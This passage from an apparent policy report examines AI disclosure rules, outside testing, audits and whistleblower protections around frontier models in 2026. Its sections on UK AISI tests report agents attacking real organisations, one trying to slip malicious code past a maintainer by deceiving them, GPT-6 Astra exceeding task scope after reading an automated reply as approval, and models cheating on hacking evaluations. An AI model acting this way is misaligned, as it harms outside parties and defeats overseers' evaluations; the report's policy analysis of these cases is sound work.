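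The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this includes most internal models. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and "service" can include the developer's own use.

Recital 97 also contains an exemption for models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the recital supports Kwon and Casper's reading for frontier models. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so a developer could still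 contest that reading.

Kwon and Casper write that the AI Office mainly receives a high-level framework for internal models, because the Code ties detailed model reports to placing a model on the market. But if they are right that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well, and their description may be too pessimistic.

### Quarterly reports on models that change daily

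Kwon and Casper illustrate the timing problem with a model that a developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure. The next quarterly summary under California's law might mention the result, but the law also lets the developer choose a different "reasonable" schedule.

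OpenAI took 25 days to change GPT-6 Astra's hacking rating. At that pace, a developer could make three such changes between one quarterly summary and the next.

The EU Code requires developers to update their model reports in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. But the developer makes this judgment itself. If ten changes each raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 5%, the total increase is 63%, yet a company that compares each version only with the previous one might consider none of the changes important. Comparing each version with the last one it reported would solve this.

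### The information an agency needs before it can ask

Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. Whether a law covers a developer or model may depend on how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. An agency can demand these facts only from a company within its jurisdiction, but it needs some of them to show that it has jurisdiction.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even model weights from AI developers. But the department would first have to know which developers to ask, and if a company never released its model, officials might never find out that the model existed.

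Governments can easily identify most developers of the largest models, because few companies can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations and most of them are well known. A company that trains in secret could still escape notice, but New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement with the state. California has no such requirement. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, and a developer may learn this before training ends.

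Officials can identify a developer more easily than its internal models. The New York register will name developers but not their internal models. California's summaries cover risk assessments, but developers don't have to attach the test data or logs. An official who reads in a summary that internal use poses little risk can't tell which models the company considered.

Officials can use a subpoena to demand information without waiting for a report under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued one to OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. But his investigation began with the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public. This fits Kwon and Casper's argument that officials don't use their powers to demand information until they learn from an outside source where to look. Lecher (2026) reports in *California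 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he said the company had still failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers file incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can report incidents there too.

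Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many reports developers have filed. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, but only for incidents. A total of zero would be as hard to interpret as the lack of a report from a single developer. The totals will also be hard to keep anonymous because so few companies file.

The incidents that became public suggest that the law covers very little. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or a case in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Legislators evidently wrote the law's definition of an incident with disasters in mind, rather than break-ins like those in 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She also said it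 was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed.

The Carnegie Endowment published a more favourable assessment in November. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a critical first step. On their account, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

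Although the law is in its eleventh month, Singer and colleagues also treat some basic questions as open, such as which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Most of the checking they describe is not yet in place. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a model or a log. California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire them.

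One contributor to the report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The report benefits from their expertise, but its favorable view of the law isn't that of complete outsiders.

California used older law to sue OpenAI. Its suit of 16 November accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court case can bring out far more evidence than an incident report, but it starts after the damage and may take years. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that include wider incident reporting.

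### The first European requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and issued its first binding information requests that month. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can ask for the documentation that developers must keep and for anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. A company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its turnover.

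California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. If a developer's short description of an incident leaves out how the model got in, the office can ask, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer.

The Commission might get around the circularity Kwon and Casper describe by asking a known developer to list every internal model above the threshold. But the developer could reply that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, and the Commission would then have to defend its reading of Recital 97 before it got the list.

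## How outsiders can check what developers say

The European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer only if it finds out that the answer was misleading. This usually requires someone to compare the answer with evidence that the developer didn't select.

Disclosure means a developer tells an outsider something. Access means the outsider can test the model or inspect records directly. Verification means independently determining whether a disclosure is true and complete.

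Access to a system does not always let outsiders verify a developer's claims about it. If a developer says its filter catches 99% of harmful requests and an outsider finds three ways past it in a week of attacks, the claim could still be true. Checking it would require a test on a fair sample of harmful requests. Outsiders can also verify some claims without access. For example, anyone with a computer can check the Lean proofs in OpenAI's mathematics papers without using the model that wrote them.

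Outsiders can verify that a disclosure is true more easily than they can verify that it is complete. An investigator could confirm a break-in that Anthropic disclosed by asking the organisation concerned. The investigator would have to search Anthropic's records to confirm that there were no others, and Anthropic's own first search missed a break-in.

### Levels of access

| What the outsider gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
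|---|---|---|
| The product that customers use | Whether the safeguards stop a particular attack | What the model can do without them |
| A version with filters or refusals switched off | The least the model can do | How staff use the model inside the company |
| The model files | Internal signs that the model recognises a test; how easily someone could retrain it | What the model has done so far |
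| Training data and records | Whether the model saw the test questions in training | How the model behaves in use |
| Internal logs | Incidents, unread alerts, changes that nobody reviewed | Why managers accepted a risk |
| Interviews with staff | Disagreements, skipped tests, reasons for a decision | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An outsider with only the model files could study the model for months without learning that it broke into a company's computer systems last week. The logs could show the break-in, but it would be hard to tell from them alone whether the model would do it again.

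Developers have reasons to limit every kind of access, since model files are worth stealing and logs contain trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. This protects the secrets, but the public then has to trust the third party.

### American government testing

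Government testers mostly get the model itself, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, staff from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings. Officials could therefore test a model using secret information that no developer has, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities.

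When NIST announced the agreements, it didn't mention access to model files, training data or internal logs, or say who may end an agreement. But no law requires developers to take part, so a company can presumably leave, or stay and send its models too late for a thorough test.

The government can disrupt the arrangement too. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of running CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement and continued to take part. But many of the people who know how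 to test frontier models have worked for a developer, and CAISI will struggle to hire them if that work disqualifies them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Courtney Rozen of Reuters describes these partners as organisations outside the government, so the 30 days may end well before the public gets the model.

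Thirty days is the maximum for early government access, and the government would often get the model after the developer's staff did. Claude Mythos Preview reached selected organisations 42 days after Anthropic's staff got an early version. If the order had applied and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have received the model 12 days after staff did.

The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers, so a developer can't tell from public information whether its model qualifies. It can ask, but asking is also voluntary. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

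The order also allows for nondisclosure terms, which may stop testers from publishing what they find. If officials discovered that a model was dangerous and the developer released it anyway, the officials might be unable to tell anyone. They also couldn't use the order to block the release, because it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that the agencies finished the detailed framework for these tests by the deadline at the start of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before their briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Without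 the text, a company that officials didn't brief can hardly decide whether to join, and the public can't tell whether a developer that says it "took part" did everything the framework specifies.

### What UK AISI found in July

UK AISI has no legal right to models, training data or logs either, but it publishes far more about its results. By May 2026 it had announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to the list of work on its website.

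UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

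Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), where it took both of its actions. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. UK AISI had also deliberately switched off the filters and allowed internet access, and it had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions.

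Access to the models produced evidence missing from developers' disclosures. UK AISI wrote that it had never seen a model act so autonomously and deceptively in the real world without specific prompting. But this evidence came late, from runs more than six weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted organisations on 9 June.

The incident also shows that outside testing carries risks. UK AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it wasn't watching the exercise as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the exercise within about an hour. Anthropic took months to find its own break-ins, but the agents at UK AISI still had three days to contact strangers from a government network. A testing body that receives models without safeguards needs good security, and an underfunded one may be safer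 with less access.

UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and planned a review of the incident by METR. An outside review of a government body that checks developers seems sensible, since a tester has its own reasons to play down a mistake.

### Two opposite results for Astra

UK AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how outside testing can change the conclusions drawn from a developer's own results. In a simulation with its hacking filters off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

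OpenAI ranked the models the other way round in Astra's system card. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket.

Both results may well be right. Most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably routine work, whereas UK AISI gave the models a security test in which attacking something was part of the task. Astra could behave better than Sol when writing ordinary code and worse when hacking. Someone who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to be safer in both settings.

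UK AISI's figure also needs caution. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some attacks. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. The institute considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

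Outside tests can also support a developer's claims. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the most secure part of its hardest simulated company network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results fit OpenAI's September decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, which outsiders could not independently assess at the time.

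The December result came from a test in which UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But UK AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost only $168, so a larger budget would be easy to find.

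Even a well-funded government tester has trouble keeping up with new models. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated network and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI published its result for GPT-6 Astra 89 days after OpenAI began to release the model. It also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read what a model did before they can trust its score.

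A government tester has one advantage over every developer because it can put models from competing companies through the same test. OpenAI can't compare GPT-6 Astra with an unreleased Claude model, but UK AISI could if both companies agreed. Testing a model can't show how many incidents its developer has had or whether managers ignored a warning, so outsiders need to consult records and people to find out.

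### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor examines what a company does as well as what its model can do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest thing to an audit that the public can read about in any detail. Anthropic gave METR internal documents for these reviews and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Charnock and colleagues quote the description of the documents as "pre-existing internal materials". This matters because an email that an engineer wrote to get a problem fixed is better evidence than a summary that the company later wrote for its reviewer.

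The reviewer still depends on the company to find the right documents. METR couldn't consider the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic hadn't found it yet. But preparing for an outside review can also make a company look where it hadn't looked before. In August, Anthropic found the break-in this way. Charnock and colleagues also cite 2005 research that found employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

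Reviews like these happen at intervals. If an auditor spends three weeks a year inside a company, the auditor is absent for the other 94% of the year, and a model may change a great deal between visits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not other developers did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

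Embedded evaluators could observe hidden action, such as a team that stops reviewing a model's code changes a week before a deadline. Neither a system card nor a test of the finished model would show this. How much the evaluators learn will depend on terms such as which meetings they may attend, whether they can search the logs without asking, and whom they may tell. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may also start to see things as the staff do. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

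### The White House accord

Six companies promised outside audits in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. Under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".

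Auditing whether a company's controls operate as intended is narrower than verifying what the company tells the public. Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to read one session in a hundred, and the software does so reliably. An auditor could truthfully report that the controls are operating as intended even if there was a break-in during the other 99 sessions. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord doesn't promise them to the government or the public.

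Nobody can enforce the accord. It has no penalties, no agency in charge and no government certification, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for their tests. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on some dates:

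| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet |

According to a White House statement reported by CNA, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. A good auditor could use that month to object to weak standards. But if the companies write the standards alone, the auditor may check only whether each company follows rules it wrote itself.

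The signatories also plan to meet regularly and develop common standards, which would make audits easier to compare. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A standard from a public body such as NIST would carry less antitrust risk.

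### Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it can choose a lenient one or replace a strict one. This gives auditors who want their contracts renewed a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

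The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. AI audits would also be harder to repeat, because there is no agreed measure of a model's danger. But the basic change is easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and check a sample of their work. The main obstacle may be that few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

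A company can also silence an auditor through the contract. It has a good reason to check a report for trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses before publication, but no comparable reason to control the conclusion. A contract could let the company remove details but allow the auditor to state publicly what it concluded, whether it received everything it asked for and whether the company removed anything important. For example, Apollo Research's judgement that it could learn little about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without more experiments was useful to outsiders and revealed no secrets.

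The public pays for the government testers CAISI and UK AISI, so developers can't cut their budgets. But a developer can stop sending them models, and a tester that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access. UK AISI has so far published unflattering results about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. With a legal right of access, it wouldn't have to rely on the companies' willingness to keep sharing models after such results.

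### What employees can report

Employees are especially useful for checking whether a disclosure is complete, because they can tell outsiders that a piece of evidence exists. An employee with direct knowledge can report that a manager cancelled an evaluation because the result might delay the launch, that an early draft of the risk report rated the danger higher, or that the company knows of a break-in it hasn't disclosed. Outsiders can't learn any of this by testing the model.

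An employee may also be wrong or know only part of what happened. An engineer who knows that the company dropped one test might not know that another team ran a better one. So an employee's report is usually a starting point for an investigation. Agencies often don't know where to look, and a report can help officials identify which documents to demand.

Confidentiality agreements normally forbid staff to reveal what they learn at work, but some companies have also restricted criticism. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't enforce the terms. A promise not to criticise can stop someone from saying that they no longer trust the company's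 safety work, even though saying so reveals no secret.

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and from punishing them for doing so. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

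Under these conditions, an OpenAI employee would probably have had little or no protection for warning the Australian government in August 2026, while the company was still gathering facts, that an agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. An engineer outside the safety and security teams might not count as a protected employee. The breach probably didn't involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and the Australian government isn't on the list of people to whom the employee may report.

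### When concealment pays

Economists have a simple way of estimating whether a penalty will stop a company from hiding something. It goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will conceal a fact if

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion gets an alarming test result a week before a launch. If it reports the result honestly, it will have to delay the launch by a month to improve its safeguards, whereas hiding the result would let it launch on time and earn an extra $100 million. That figure is assumed for illustration, but it isn't extravagant, since it equals about two days' turnover.

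| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty if the chance of detection is 10% | Chance of detection at which concealment stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $100,000 | None |
| Repeat violation in Illinois, and perhaps New York | $3 million | $300,000 | None |
| EU | $600 million | $60 million | 17% |

Under the state laws, concealment is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught. California's maximum fine equals the company's gain from about seven hours of the earlier launch. With a 10% chance of detection, California would need a penalty of $1 billion, a thousand times the present maximum, to cancel the gain. A prosecutor might count several violations, but even with certain detection and the maximum fine for each, it would take more than 100 to make concealment unprofitable.

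The EU's penalty is large enough that the outcome depends on the chance of detection. Suppose each employee who knows about the hidden result has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%, the expected penalty is $58 million, and concealment costs the company less than disclosure. If 30 people know, the chance rises to 45% and the expected penalty to $273 million, so disclosure costs less. A company could therefore reduce its risk by telling fewer people, which would also leave fewer people to deal with the danger.

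Auditors and testers also raise the chance of detection. If five people know about a concealed result and an auditor has a separate 10% chance of finding it, the combined chance of detection is about 19%. The expected penalty is then $112 million, just enough to make concealment unprofitable. This assumes the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it usually imposed half, the chance of detection would have to reach 33% to make concealment unprofitable.

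A developer caught lying could lose sales as well as pay a fine. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, and a developer that had lied about a dangerous model could expect worse. If the company in the example lost three months of sales, worth $300 million, after being caught, concealment would stop being profitable at a 33% chance of detection, even in California. Almost all of this deterrence would come from the lost sales rather than the fine. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to it. The figures show how little the state penalties would restrain a developer that wanted to lie, but they don't predict that developers will lie, because many employees and executives obey the law without doing this calculation.

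A higher penalty for hiding test results would also give developers more reason to skip the test, so a law with such a penalty would need to require the test as well.

The calculation also treats the company as a single person. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch may gain from hiding a bad result even when the company loses, because the shareholders pay most of the fine. SB 53's civil penalties fall on the developer, not on the executive who made the decision.

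## The argument for mandatory disclosure to governments

A fine for a false report deters nobody unless the law requires a report in the first place. Existing laws require some reports, but a general duty on developers to tell governments what they know would go much further. The argument for such a duty has five premises:

1. Developers hold information that would change what a government does.
2. They will not share enough of it by choice.
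3. A legal duty would bring it in, in a true and usable form.
4. The government would use it well.
5. The gains would exceed the costs.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true. But legislators can often make a weak premise more plausible by changing the disclosure duty, which is why much of the disagreement is about how to design that duty.

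### Facts that would change a decision

The encryption findings that AI companies reported in late 2026 are good evidence for the first premise, because the NSA issued urgent advice to operators of sensitive networks on the day the agencies disclosed the findings.

Facts about unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI is advancing. METR spent months investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The results from internal models rule out the argument that nothing had changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, which someone who saw only public models could still make. The findings surprised even specialists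 such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A government that knew how fast AI was progressing could adjust how often it revises its safety standards. If progress has doubled in speed, an agency that revises its standards every two years now falls as far behind as one that used to revise them every four.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) lists other things officials could do with early reports, such as securing vulnerable systems and writing better policy. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model has a new hacking ability, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

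Officials most want to know whether a model is dangerous, and disclosure often can't settle that because developers don't know either. Disclosure would still help, because many decisions depend on simpler facts that a developer does know, such as which models it has, which systems those models have broken into and how closely anyone watches them.

### The case for self-policing

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy, and developers tend to disclose least when the results are worst. Some people still think companies should police themselves. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarizes Mark Zuckerberg as arguing that developers already have "strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, takes the milder position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation "can be effective"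 but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government. President Trump rejects binding rules altogether. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes him as writing that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" is a strong and smart president.

Zuckerberg's argument has some merit. A company whose agents break into hospitals will lose customers, and it can change its monitoring overnight, while a law may take years. Companies also publish useful figures without being legally required to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to its September post, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also includes less flattering results, such as a 25% success rate at writing some kinds of code.

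A company's natural incentives cover only harm that affects the company itself. For example, OpenAI did not warn the Australian government about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days. A company can also withhold whatever it likes from a voluntary report. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish them, but a legal duty to disclose could have let officials read them in confidence.

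OpenAI no longer defends purely voluntary arrangements. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, posted by its chief global affairs officer on 9 September 2026, calls for mandatory national rules, including common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026). The rules would cover only the few well-funded companies that develop the most capable models. Developers would also have to send "prompt written notice" to organisations whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This requirement would probably have covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to the Australian government the day after the post. However, it should specify how many days "prompt" allows.

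Large companies may have selfish reasons to want regulation. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". A disclosure duty limited to the largest developers would reduce this worry, because it would mostly burden the companies asking for it.

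A company may also have an innocent reason to want a disclosure rule that binds everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers may be reluctant to report their problems unless competitors face the same exposure.

### What the proposals would require

Kolt and colleagues propose the widest range of reports. Developers would tell the government about current and upcoming training runs, evaluations, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, incidents and near misses. Independent experts would see the information about risks and safeguards but not the commercially sensitive details of how developers train their models. Other developers would see the same information as the experts, but only if they also submitted reports. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors worked, so at least some people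 in the industry thought such reporting was workable.

O'Brien and colleagues focus more on what happens after a report arrives. They borrow from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the people who can repair it before telling the public. They propose a federal coordinator that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and others, pick out the important reports and pass them to agencies that can respond.

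The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wants companies to publish much of what they know. CSET suggests that reports on capabilities and incidents that need more careful handling go to CAISI or the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which would pass them on. It also wants a secure line through which employees can tell the government when a company breaks its commitments, possibly with payments to compensate them for damage to their careers.

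Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, focuses on AI that helps build AI. In October 2026, it issued a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes such a duty in detail. The duty would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

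| Proposal | What developers report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training runs, tests, incidents, near misses, safeguards | Government; parts go to experts and other participating developers | Left open |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Evidence of dangerous capabilities | A federal coordinator, then agencies that can respond | Before the capability becomes public |
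| CSET | Sensitive capabilities and incidents | A body such as CAISI | Left open |
| ARI, August blueprint | How far AI has automated AI research, and how people oversee it | Federal regulator, mostly in confidence | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change |
| Lehane | Serious incidents | Affected organisations and the federal government | "Prompt" for affected organisations |

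ARI wants figures that an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to autonomous research. Estimates of how many researchers' work the AI does would only supplement these. This is sensible because a company can't easily dispute its own computing records, whereas Anthropic's index of how much work Claude "leads" depends on judgements by Claude.

Developers would also report what share of the AI's autonomous work a person examines. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code in a day, and five of them are sabotage. If staff read a random 1% of the changes, they have a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If they read 20%, the chance is 67%. An agency that learned staff read only 1% would know to ask what other checks the company had.

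Several bills of this kind are before Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that two Democratic and two Republican senators have a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a 269-page House draft from June with a transparency framework similar to California's. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win a supermajority in the new Congress. It might need one, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes.

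### When reporting discourages testing

The third premise fails if a duty to report makes developers search less thoroughly for problems. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that a test would show whether it can. If it can, fixing the model before release would cost the company $10 million, and releasing it unfixed would cost an average of $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Without a reporting duty, the developer expects to lose $2 million if it tests (20% of $10 million) and $10 million if it doesn't (20% of $50 million), so it tests.

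Now suppose the developer has to report a bad result, and the government's response delays the launch at a cost of another $100 million. Testing has an expected cost of $22 million, while not testing still costs $10 million, so the developer skips the test. In one case out of five, it releases a dangerous model that it would otherwise have fixed. The government learns nothing with or without the duty to report, so in this case the duty is worse than none.

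The usual remedy is to require the test as well. In this example, skipping the test saves the developer $12 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make testing worthwhile, but a fine above $12 million would if the government always noticed a missing test.

ARI's blueprint would require developers to explain how they evaluate each type of risk, and government examiners could discover that an evaluation never took place. Developers also wouldn't be penalised solely for a truthful disclosure. This is a good rule, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the example, where the developer fears a delay rather than a fine.

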